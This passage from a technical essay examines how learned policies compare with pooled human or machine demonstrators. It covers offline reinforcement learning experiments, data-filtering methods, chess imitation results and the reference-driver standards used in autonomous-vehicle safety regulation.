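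A rival method, RaMDP, lowers the reward of rarely recorded actions and needs no reference policy. With 10,000 steps, it averaged 3.16, compared with 2.97 for ordinary SPIBB with the neural-network copy. But 1% of RaMDP's runs fell below 0.23, while 1% of SPIBB's fell below 2.15.

These figures measure how an unlucky set of records affects a policy's average score, so they don't show how often individual flights go badly. A policy that earns 3 points on every flight has the same average as one that earns 4 on four flights out of five and goes too fast on the fifth. Both would count as safe improvements on 2.27. Simão and colleagues did not report how often the helicopter went too fast.

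A single policy also generated all the data in both tasks. The experiments therefore measure the loss in performance from estimating a reference policy, but not any loss from mixing demonstrators.

### Weighting episodes by their return

Hong and colleagues did mix their data, in 2023. They took records of four simulated robots moving at random and replaced 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of them with better ones. The better records came either from an expert or from a "medium" policy with a third of the expert's performance. The team then trained four algorithms on each mixture:

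- Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions.
- TD3+BC adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.
- CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that the program favours more than the records do.
- IQL improves on the recorded behaviour in a single step.

All four stay close to the pooled policy. This keeps them away from actions whose results nobody recorded, but it also keeps them close to the behaviour of the novice who supplied most of the data. The next table shows the scores of behaviour cloning with expert data, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert. In each cell, the first number is for plain cloning and the second for cloning that gives high-return episodes more weight.

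| Robot | 1% expert | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.04 / 0.87 | 0.05 / 1.05 | 0.04 / 1.10 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 1.01 | 0.03 / 1.06 | 0.01 / 1.08 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.02 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.92 |
| Ant | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.31 / 1.08 | 0.34 / 1.19 | 0.44 / 1.21 |

Plain cloning scores only 0.04 on Hopper even though half of the data come from an expert, probably because the percentages count steps, while the pooled policy's value depends on shares of episodes. A robot that hops at random soon falls, so its half of the data contains many short episodes. Hong and colleagues report the spread of returns above their mean, which would equal p(1 − p)² if the expert always scored 1, the novice always scored 0, and p were the expert's share of the episodes. Equal shares would give 0.125. The reported figure for this Hopper mixture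 is 0.025, which fits an expert share of about 2.6%.

The pool therefore scores only about 0.03, so a clone that scores 0.04 meets the "no worse than" guarantee. The guarantee is almost useless here because the robot can barely hop.

Plain cloning doesn't always match the pool's average score either. HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so half of the steps are also half of the episodes. With expert data, the clone scored 0.80 against a pool average of about 0.46, but with medium data it scored only 0.10 against about 0.21.

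### What weighting does to the reference

To weight the episodes, Hong and colleagues rescale the returns so that the worst recorded episode has G = 0 and the best has G = 1. Episode i then gets the weight

w_i = exp(G_i / α) / Σ exp(G_j / α)

The experiments use α = 0.1 for IQL and TD3+BC and α = 0.2 for CQL. At 0.2 the best episode counts 148 times as much as the worst, and at 0.1 about 22,000 times as much. Weighting leaves the learning algorithm unchanged but changes the pooled policy it stays close to. If an expert with a return of 1 supplies 1% of the episodes and a novice with a return of 0 supplies the rest, weighting raises the reference policy's average return from 0.01 to 0.60 at α = 0.2, and to 0.996 at α = 0.1.

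Averaged over the robots, all four algorithms did better with weighted data at every mixture. When better data made up 5–10% of the mixture, they matched the same algorithms trained only on expert records. Weighting made little difference on 30 standard datasets that already contained many good episodes.

The higher reference depends on fewer records. With 1,000 episodes, ten of them from the expert, the weights at α = 0.1 give an effective sample size (1/Σw²) of about ten episodes. An appendix to the 2023 paper mistakenly replaces the number of episodes in Simão and colleagues' bound with N²Σw², which increases as the effective sample size shrinks, so putting all the weight on one episode would appear to make the estimated policy more accurate.

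Weighting by return also changes how much harm the reference permits. Suppose each episode by Ana, Ben and Cy earned exactly that person's average. At α = 0.2, Cy's weight rises from 20% to 92%, so a designer who weights the records this way has in effect chosen Cy as the reference, perhaps without noticing. The reference's return rises from 70 to 88, and its harm rate rises from 2.2% to 7.4%.

Recent work looks for good behaviour in units smaller than an episode. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) warns that weighting whole episodes can still let poor decisions into the learned policy, because an episode may contain good decisions in some phases and bad ones in others. *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes extracting the high-quality segments instead. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning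 from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) describes a filter that uses verbal labels for single actions and keeps only runs of 2, 3, 5 or 10 positive labels. On two tasks, programs trained this way were competitive with the alternatives. A finer filter might keep Ben's good decisions and drop his bad ones, but it will also keep Cy's rushing if whoever writes the labels approves of it.

### Luck mistaken for skill

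Weighting by return is sound if the same actions always lead to the same result. Otherwise a high return may come from luck. Hong and colleagues give an example in which one action always earns 0.6, and the other earns 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin. If the designer keeps only episodes that earned more than 0.8, all the remaining episodes are winning tosses, so the policy that produced them appears to earn 1 on average when it actually earns 0.5.

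The smoother weights have the same problem. If each action makes up half of the records, the pool's expected return is 0.55. Weighting at α = 0.1 gives the coin toss 96% of the weight. The weighted returns average 0.99, but the weighted policy's expected return is only 0.50, less than that of the pool it was meant to improve on.

This problem is worse when some episodes are harmful. If Cy's 16 harmful episodes earned low rewards, weighting removes them and keeps the 184 in which the same driving happened to go well. The weighted records would then contain almost no harm, but a program that learned from them would still drive like Cy.

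The team's second weighting rule subtracts the pool's expected return for the episode's starting point, so the luck of an easy start is not mistaken for skill. On the four robots, the two rules did about equally well, probably because the episodes all start in much the same way.

Hong and colleagues also ran three simple control tasks in which a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time, and both rules still beat unweighted data. But this noise affects cautious and reckless policies alike. The coin example is dangerous because only one of its two actions is a gamble, and Cy and Ana differ in the same way.

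### Where the demonstrators agree and where they don't

Weighting changes the reference policy but still keeps the program equally close to it in every situation. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, argue that this is a poor fit for human records. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in very different ways. A program should therefore follow the records closely at the light and choose more freely when merging.

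One experiment used a maze with narrow corridors and wide rooms. The recorded moves nearly all lead towards the goal in the corridors, but they go in every direction in the rooms because a wrong step there doesn't hit a wall. CQL and another standard method copied these aimless moves and got stuck in the rooms. Loosening the constraint that kept them close to the recorded moves made them hit the corridor walls.

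No single setting of α works because CQL's penalty depends on how common an action is, regardless of how good it is. CQL lowers an action's estimated value by α(π/μ − 1), where μ is the action's pooled probability and π is its probability under the program. Suppose the best move in a room makes up 5% of the records there, and a bad move in a corridor also makes up 5% of the records there. If the program always makes these moves, CQL lowers the estimated value of each by 19α.

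Singh and colleagues' method, ReDS, trains a second policy to find actions that are common in the records but have poor estimated results, and also lowers the values of those actions. The program can then choose better recorded actions more often. This approximates a "support constraint", which limits the program to recorded actions without requiring it to take them at the recorded rates. In the maze, ReDS reached the goal 80% of the time.

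The next table gives results for larger tasks. In "noisy" mazes, the variety of recorded actions differs from place to place, and in "biased" mazes, certain routes appear more often in the records.

| Task | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 50 | 45 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | 6.5 | 15.1 |
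| Robot arm, easy sorting | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Robot arm, hard sorting | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS helped most where the variety of recorded behaviour changed most from state to state. It also did better overall on ten Atari games with records from two or five policies. But two earlier methods with support constraints scored zero in all four mazes, so support constraints don't work without a good implementation. In the mazes and robot tasks, the team picked the best version of each program by testing it in the simulator, which a designer who has only recordings can't do.

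A support constraint permits more harm than a rule that stays close to the pool. In the earlier example with three actions, the pool rushes 10.8% of the time, and a program that stays close to the pool rushes at about that rate. A program with a support constraint is allowed to rush every time because rushing appears in Cy's records, and it will do so if rushing has the highest estimated return.

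The choice between the two kinds of constraint is still relevant. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes keeping the program near data-supported actions as a common strategy and studies how large the improvement step should be.

### Beating the best single demonstrator

MAMBA, MAPS and RPI, the algorithms in which demonstrators take over live episodes, aim higher than the pool.

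In 2020, Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated tasks with up to eight weak demonstrators. On the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart, the demonstrators scored between 9 and 87. On the hardest, a four-legged robot, they scored between 776 and 1,051. MAMBA learned faster than a method that imitated only the best demonstrator, and adding strictly worse demonstrators often helped further. The benefit was smaller on the more complex robots. The learner has to estimate what each demonstrator would score from every state, and with a fixed number of training episodes, adding demonstrators makes each estimate less accurate.

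Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that MAPS beat the best of three demonstrators on three of four tasks. The exception was a walking-robot task, where they suspect the demonstrators were already good and the learner's estimates of their returns were poor early in training. In a running task, MAPS soon selected the best demonstrator most of the time, while MAMBA kept selecting all three equally often.

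RPI did better than the best of three demonstrators on all eight tasks Liu and colleagues tried. Some of this success comes from learning by trial and error. In most tasks with frequent rewards, a program that learned this way without any demonstrators eventually overtook the programs that only imitated. A separate test on the cart-and-pole task is better evidence that combining demonstrators helps, because RPI scored 645 with all three and less than 600 with any one of them.

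The demonstrators in these tests were neural networks, many of them saved at different stages of training, so they differed in skill. None was deliberately cautious or reckless, so the results provide little evidence about groups in which the best performer is also the most dangerous.

The reporting also favours the learners. The MAPS and RPI papers plot the best return so far, which can never fall. A program that scored 50, then 90, then 20 would appear as 50, 90, 90. This measure is reasonable for a designer who can test every version in a simulator and keep the best, but it doesn't show what happened to the people on the road while the program scored 20.

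### What benchmark averages leave out

The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to training runs. If a program does at least as well as its reference in all n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The next table applies this formula to each experiment, as if every run had passed.

| Experiment | Runs per setting | Failure rate still possible | Lower tail |
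|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, random environments | 250,000 | 0.001% | Worst 1% of runs |
| SPIBB, helicopter | 1,000 | 0.3% | Worst 10% and 1% of runs |
| Episode weighting | 5 | 45% | None; main score drops the worst quarter |
| ReDS, mazes | 3 | 63% | None |
| MAMBA | 8 | 31% | None; medians |
| MAPS | 5 | 45% | None; best return so far |
| RPI | 5 | 45% | None; best return so far |

To support a δ of 5%, a program would need to pass 59 runs in a row. Only the SPIBB tests had enough runs, and they also drew new records for each run, as the guarantee requires. Hong and colleagues trained five times on the same records, which shows how much the outcome depends on chance during training but not how often a different set of records would lead to a bad program.

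Averaging results over many tasks doesn't show that a guarantee holds in the one environment where the designer will use the program. Hong and colleagues found that weighting the data had more than a 70% chance of outperforming unweighted training in a randomly chosen run on mixed data. But a program trained on weighted data can beat one trained on unweighted data and still do worse than its reference policy.

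None of the seven experiments in the table counted harm separately from return. Falls or collisions would have been easy to count in many of these simulators, but a useful count needs more test episodes than researchers usually run. Hong and colleagues tested each trained program for 20 episodes. A program as dangerous as Cy would get through 20 episodes without harm 19% of the time.

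## Experiments on recordings of human demonstrators

The weak demonstrators in the simulated mixtures were mostly programs that acted at random, whereas a weak human demonstrator usually completes the task, but slowly and after several tries. Discarding that person's episodes may therefore do more harm than good. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*.

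### Six operators and a square nut

Six people used smartphones to steer simulated robot arms over the internet. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of a task. In the Square task, the robot picks up a square nut and places it on a rod. The experienced pair took 185 steps on average, or about nine seconds, and the inexperienced pair took 357. In the easier Can task, the robot moves a drinks can from one bin to another.

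The team trained two kinds of imitator on subsets of the dataset now called robomimic. The memoryless one chooses each movement from the current observation alone. The other has a recurrent network that also uses up to ten earlier steps, or half a second. The table gives their success rates.

| Data | Episodes | Square, no memory | Square, memory | Can, no memory | Can, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
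| Worse pair | 100 | 22% | 39% | 57% | 92% |
| Better pair | 100 | 59% | 66% | 83% | 99% |
| Better and worse pairs | 200 | 47% | 73% | 76% | 100% |
| Better and middle pairs | 200 | 57% | 74% | 91% | 100% |
| All six people | 300 | 53% | 78% | 86% | 100% |
| One separate expert | 200 | 79% | 84% | 95% | 100% |

On Square, adding the worse pair's data made the memoryless learner do 12 percentage points worse and the learner with memory do seven points better. The learner with memory did better on the full set of six people's data than on any smaller subset. Quality still matters when the number of episodes is the same, since 200 episodes from one expert beat 200 from any two pairs. But a designer with a fixed set of recordings can only delete bad episodes, not replace them with good ones. Deleting the four weaker people's episodes would have made the learner with memory do 12 points worse.

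Each figure averages three training runs, whose results sometimes had a standard deviation of more than six points, so small differences mean little. The success rates are also too high, because the team tested 40 versions of each program during training, with 50 attempts per version, and reported the best. If all 40 versions had a true success rate of 70%, the best would show about 84% on average. Someone with only recordings can't run these tests to choose a version. When Mandlekar and colleagues instead picked the final version or the one with the lowest prediction error, the success rate fell by 10% to 100% of its value.

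The recordings contain only completed tasks, so the pooled success rate in the data is 100%. No program in the table matched that on Square, and the one trained on all six operators needs a tolerance ζ of 22 points. The operators' actual success rate was presumably below 100%, but nobody can estimate it from recordings that leave out their failures.

### Why memory changes the value of weak data

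Suppose two recordings show the gripper just above the nut. An experienced operator is lowering it, while an inexperienced one has just missed the nut and is raising it again. The robot's position is the same in both cases, and the standard observations don't include its speed. A memoryless learner that fits both recordings can only choose between up and down at random, 20 times a second. A learner that remembers the last half second can tell which movement it is making and finish it. This is the same problem as in the two forks example, except that here memory supplies the missing history.

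Once the learner can separate the two situations, the weaker operators' data may even be more useful than the experienced pair's. It contains missed grasps and the recoveries that followed, which a robot needs when it misses. The experienced pair seldom missed, so their data covers those states poorly.

The study doesn't isolate either mechanism, and memory isn't always enough. IRIS, a learner that uses memory to choose its movements and estimated values to choose its next goal, scored 60% on the better pair's data, 57% with the worse pair added and 53% on all six.

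### Why offline reinforcement learning did poorly

Offline reinforcement learning did poorly on the six people's Square data, although it learns which actions lead to better results and so should suit mixed data. BCQ, one such method, succeeded 14% of the time, and CQL, the method that lowers its estimates for unusual actions, less than 1%. On records from partly trained programs, BCQ reached 91% on a simple lifting task where memoryless imitation reached 65%.

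One likely reason is that the reward gave the learner little information. The robot earned 1 for finishing and nothing before that, and every recorded episode finished, so the reward distinguished good demonstrations from bad ones only by speed. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the team used for CQL, success is worth 0.16 at the start of an average episode by the experienced pair and 0.03 at the start of one by the inexperienced pair. The learner has to trace that difference back through hundreds of steps.

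A second dataset shows that this can't be the whole explanation. One operator recorded 100 pairs of episodes from identical starting positions, putting the can in the bin in one and throwing it aside in the other. Although the data contained plenty of failures, BCQ succeeded only 45% of the time and CQL 6%, while the imitator with memory reached 70% without using the rewards. IRIS did best, with 75%. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest combining value estimates with memory, which BCQ and CQL both lack. CQL also failed on machine-generated Can data, so its poor results were not due only to the use of human demonstrations.

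### Scoring demonstrations by how predictable they are

More recent work tries to choose individual episodes instead of whole people. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score each demonstration by its contribution to

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A|S) measures how unpredictable they remain once the state is known. A demonstrator who always turns left in one state and right in another, equally common state scores one bit. A demonstrator who turns at random or always turns left scores zero. The method compresses states and actions into short lists of numbers, estimates the score from each record's nearest neighbours, and drops the episodes with the lowest average scores.

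On robomimic's Can task, a memoryless imitator that saw only camera images did over 10% better when trained on the filtered data than on all of it. On Square, this filter was the only one tested that improved on training with all the data. But on a real robot putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than dropping half of it, even though the operators had made deliberate mistakes in half of the episodes. Hejna and colleagues think the robot needed the extra data to learn to interpret images because the task was harder.

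They also warn that the score can favour long pauses, because a robot that stands still is easy to predict. Another weakness is that the score can penalise safe behaviour. A single action contributes roughly log₂( p(a|s) / p(a) ), so it scores well if it is more common in that state than elsewhere. Suppose people slow down in 30% of all states, but only one driver in ten slows down at a dangerous gap. Slowing there scores −1.6 bits and driving on scores +0.4, so the careful minority's episodes lose points where their care matters.

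### Scoring demonstrations by their effect on the program

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, ask what each demonstration does to the finished program. They train on everything, run the program 25 times on a real robot or 100 times in simulation, and mark each attempt R = 1 for success or R = −1 for failure. For each demonstration they then estimate

influence = average over attempts of R × (how much the demonstration encouraged the actions taken)

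A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed attempts gets a negative score. The score is an estimate based on the trained network's gradients, so it doesn't require retraining the network for each demonstration.

The results depended heavily on the task. Filtering helped a lot on a two-armed robomimic task in which one arm passes a hammer to the other. A program trained on less than a third of the 300 demonstrations there beat the published result for the same type of network. On Square, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate. Agia and colleagues also filtered by robomimic's quality labels, deleting the worst operators' episodes first. This raised the average quality of the data but lowered the success rate on two of the three tasks.

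One of their real-robot tests shows how filtering by a quality score can keep the wrong behaviour. The robot had to get a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the bin there, and in 40 picked it up and moved it first. Sliding looked smoother and worked well during recording. The team then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which the camera couldn't see, and sliding stopped working. The program trained on all the demonstrations slid the bin and failed in every attempt. When trained on demonstrations filtered or selected by influence, it succeeded in 84–88% of attempts. When trained on demonstrations filtered by predictability, it still slid the bin.

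With 25 attempts, a success rate of 84% is compatible with a true rate from 64% to 95%. The method can trace failures only after they happen, which is acceptable when a robot is aiming for a bin but not when it is driving a car. It scores every failure as −1, whether the robot misses the bin or hits someone. *ATHENA* (2026), which applies the approach to larger models, uses the same two values for success and failure.

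### Labelling weak actions instead of deleting them

A designer can also keep all the data and tell the learner which actions were good. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A second network predicts how many steps remain until success. An action gets a positive label if it shortens the expected remaining time by enough, and a negative label otherwise. The model learns to produce either kind of action when given its label, and after release the user always asks for the positive kind.

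With μ for the pooled policy, the ideal result of this training is

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) × p(improvement | s, a)^β

Suppose the pool takes action A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and that A has a 0.2 probability of leading to an improvement and B has 0.8. With β = 1, the program takes each action half of the time, and with β = 2 it takes B 80% of the time. Earlier work proved that such a policy is at least as good as the pool's policy μ if the state is complete and the estimates are right. The formal guarantee behind one of the more capable recent robots is therefore relative to the pool.

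In practice the gains were much larger. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled the amount of work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains also depend on the robot's own practice and on human corrections during that practice, so they don't show how much labels help when the set of recordings is fixed.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, provide that test. They recorded 100 ordinary demonstrations of each of two tasks and another 100 in which the operators deliberately made mistakes and then recovered. The table gives success rates over 30 attempts on real robots.

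| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, ordinary data | 47% | 7% |
| Imitation, all data | 50% | 3% |
| Best earlier labelling method, all data | 57% | 33% |
| New labels, given as text | 70% | 40% |
| New labels, fed into the movement network | 90% | 57% |

Plain imitation gained almost nothing from the mistakes, but they were apparently valuable once the learner had labels identifying them. How the team fed the label to the network mattered about as much as how they computed it. But the experiment had no program trained only on the positively labelled actions, so it doesn't show that labelling the mistakes works better than deleting them.

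Both teams' labels reward speed. Wang and colleagues train a network on ordinary demonstrations to judge whether one moment is more than 30 video frames further along than another, then apply it to moments 50 frames apart. Anyone who works at less than about 60% of the ordinary pace should therefore get negative labels. If Ana stopped to check a blind corner, the program would learn to avoid stopping.

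### Chess programs that beat every player in their data

An imitator can also outperform its demonstrators without rewards, labels or filtering. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next character in written records of human chess games from the site Lichess. They trained one network on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or players' ratings.

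The team then measured each network's rating in 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. The first two reached about 1500, far above every player in their data. A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93%. The third network did not exceed its limit.

The improvement appeared only when the team lowered the sampling temperature τ, which controls how strongly a program favors its most likely move. The usual method raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a program gives three moves 50%, 30% and 20%, then τ = 1 leaves them unchanged, τ = 0.5 changes them to 66%, 24% and 11%, and τ = 0.1 gives the first move over 99%. At a temperature near zero, the program always plays the move it predicts is most common.

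Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players. Suppose that in some position each player plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A faithful copy of the pool also plays the best move 40% of the time, but a copy at low temperature plays it every time, because no single mistake is as common. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

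### What the theorem requires

Zhang and colleagues proved four results for a learner with unlimited data, assuming that all demonstrators face the same situations equally often and supply equal amounts of data.

- At τ = 1, the program can't beat the best demonstrator, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.
- At low temperatures it beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the pool's most common action does.
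- That condition holds for a single demonstrator who acts perfectly except for mistakes spread evenly over all actions.
- It also holds for several demonstrators who are each perfect in their own area and choose evenly at random elsewhere, provided the test covers at least two of the areas.

In the last case, one person who knows the answer can make the right action the most common one, even if 99 others are guessing. With 30 possible actions, the right one is chosen about 4.3% of the time (1% from the expert and 3.3% from everyone else's guesses), and each wrong one 3.3%. But detecting this gap of one percentage point takes about 6,500 records of the same situation. Most chess positions after the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the networks must have generalised from similar positions, and the theorem doesn't cover that generalisation.

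The third network's failure is consistent with the requirement that demonstrators make different mistakes. Players rated up to 1500 chose more similar moves than players rated up to 1000, which leaves less for a vote to correct. But both successful networks reached ratings of only about 1500, so a limit on what a network of that size can learn would also explain the result.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways an imitator can outperform its sources. They tested each with language models and simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world.

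Denoising is the vote described above. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. In selection, the model relies on whoever knows the subject. Its answers were nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were many experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. In generalisation, the model combines facts when no single expert knew all of them. Generalisation was the hardest of the three. The model answered 34% of questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and writing out the intermediate step raised its score to over 60%.

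Selection requires that people supply more data where they are better. For two experts a and b, let r_a and r_b be their expected rewards in a given situation, and let g_a and g_b be the probabilities that a record of that situation comes from each of them. The average of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) must be positive. That is plausible for lawyers who write about law. In driving, the opposite can hold, because the people who most often enter a dangerous situation may be those who handle it worst.

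### When most of the records contain the same mistake

Majority voting removes mistakes that differ from person to person but reinforces those that most people share. If 60% of drivers roll through a stop sign, a program trained to imitate them all does so 60% of the time, and at low temperature it does so every time. Abreu and colleagues note that people who lack expertise often share misconceptions, so a majority can't be relied on to be right.

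The program can make a mistake that few demonstrators make, if that mistake is common in the records. In one state, Ana, Ben and Cy choose between going slowly, taking a detour and rushing. If Ana and Ben each supply 40% of the records there and Cy supplies 20%, in line with their shares of the episodes, the pool goes slowly 50% of the time and rushes 11% of the time. At low temperature the program never rushes. Now suppose they face the same choice at the narrow gap, where Cy supplies 83% of the records. The pool rushes there 42% of the time and goes slowly 34% of the time. The program rushes 50% of the time at τ = 0.5, 88% at τ = 0.1, and always when τ is near zero, although two of the three people almost never rush.

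If the records named the demonstrators, the designer could give each person one vote per state. Rushing would then get 17% of the votes at the gap, and the program would go slowly. This wouldn't help if most people rushed.

Always taking the pool's most common action is therefore a different reference policy from the pooled policy. Its value can be higher than every demonstrator's, as in chess, or lower than the pool's average, and the proofs for the pooled policy don't cover it. It is also hard to evaluate from recordings. If the most common move in each position has a probability of 40%, a run of 40 such moves has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, so a program that always plays the most common move soon reaches situations that nobody recorded.

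A designer can end up with this reference by accident. In the recycling-bin test, a faithful copy of the pool would have picked up the bin in about a third of its attempts, but the program trained on all the data always slid the bin. Anyone who lowers the temperature to get steadier behaviour should compare the resulting program with the promised reference again, on both return and harm.

### What success rates and ratings leave out

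A robot that drops the nut, knocks the rod and succeeds on the third try counts as a success in all of these experiments. The worse pair's data raised the success rate of the learner with memory, but nobody recorded whether that learner also became rougher. Mandlekar and colleagues say that safety is important for real use but leave it to future work. A chess rating has the same limitation because it depends on how often a program wins. A loss after one terrible blunder counts as much as a narrow loss after 80 good moves.

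The real-robot tests were too short to reveal rare harm anyway. If all 30 attempts went without an accident, the true accident rate could still be almost 10%. Telling a rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes 4,700 attempts per program, or 78 hours of robot time at one minute each. That many attempts is practical in simulation. For every entry in the Square results, Mandlekar and colleagues ran about 6,000 test episodes, spread over three training runs and 40 versions of each program. Running the same number of episodes with one finished program, and counting drops and collisions, would have been enough to tell these rates apart.

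## Reference humans in road-safety rules and bail data

Driverless cars already carry passengers, and judges already use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. Regulators and courts therefore have to choose a reference without waiting for better proofs or longer tests. They must decide which people the machine has to match, out of thousands who differ in skill and caution.

### Three reference drivers

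| Reference | Who it includes | How people compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Everyone on the road, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers | Police-reported crashes divided by miles driven |
| Careful and competent driver | People who drive attentively and follow the rules | A list of behaviours, or formulas for when to brake |
| Always attentive driver | Nobody, since everyone looks away sometimes | A model fitted to the reactions of sober people who were watching the hazard |

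The average driver is a pooled policy that weights each person by distance driven. Using a careful and competent driver as the reference is like dropping Cy from the pool. The attentive driver is a policy that no demonstrator followed.

The choice of reference matters much more for a car that is modestly safer than the average driver than for one that is far safer. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles but have 30% of the injury crashes. All other drivers then crash at 0.70/0.95, or 74%, of the average rate. A car 20% safer than the average driver would be 9% more dangerous than this safer group, while a car 82% safer than the average driver would still be 76% safer than the group.

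### The average driver on the same streets

Waymo runs driverless taxis in five US areas and publishes their crash record. Through June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that average human drivers would have had. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

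The company matched these human drivers to its own cars by location, vehicle type and road type. It used police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where it operates, then weighted each part of a city by how much the company's cars drive there. It also raised the human injury rate, because the US road-safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

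The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night, and it counts every crash regardless of fault. It also keeps drunk and distracted drivers in the reference. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

The next table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
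|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |

The human injury-crash rate varies much more from place to place than Waymo's does. A car with three injury crashes per million miles would have less than half the human rate in San Francisco but 54% more than the human rate in Phoenix. The gap between Waymo and human drivers also depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

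An overall average can hide a weak spot of this kind, so *Ten Times Safer*, an article in the Changing Lanes newsletter, proposes requiring both a tenfold improvement overall and no set of driving conditions in which the cars do worse than people. A tenfold improvement means a 90% reduction, so Waymo would pass on serious injuries but fail on all injuries combined.

Changing the reference from all drivers to drivers of newer cars makes little difference. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest models.

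### "Careful and competent" in law

British law holds automated vehicles to a higher standard than that of the average driver. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles that aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

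The standard is not yet in use, and the official text marks section 2 as "prospective". The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles in June 2026 in its public consultation *Automated Vehicles* (2026). In the 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the UK government planned the detailed regulations for the second half of 2027.

The Act allows a standard above "careful and competent", but the draft sets the standard at "equivalent to". The Department for Transport gives three main reasons. A careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are impaired or distracted. Nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. And a stricter rule than the international one would delay the cars and whatever safety benefits they bring. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low,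 given what the cars can do.

The draft lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, rather than setting a numerical target. The department considered asking for performance similar to that of the safest few per cent of drivers, but the first British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet such a target, and crash counts are available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

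Under one of the principles, when a company uses data from human drivers or compares its cars with them, those drivers should be representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the traffic rules. If Cy earns high returns by speeding, the company should exclude Cy's trips from that data.

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a similar standard in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The standard in the draft text was safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, identifies the two resulting documents as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It notes that Canada must pass its own regulation before the framework is binding there.

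UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while the Department for Transport expected early 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185. An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, is dated June 2020 and took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations (2020).

### Turning the phrase into a driver

Regulation 157 uses formulas to describe the competent and careful driver. Its two driver models help authorities decide whether such a driver could have prevented a given crash. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on cut-ins, where a slower car moves into the lane just ahead.

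The simpler model follows fixed steps:

1. It notices the other car once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, and reaches full braking of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

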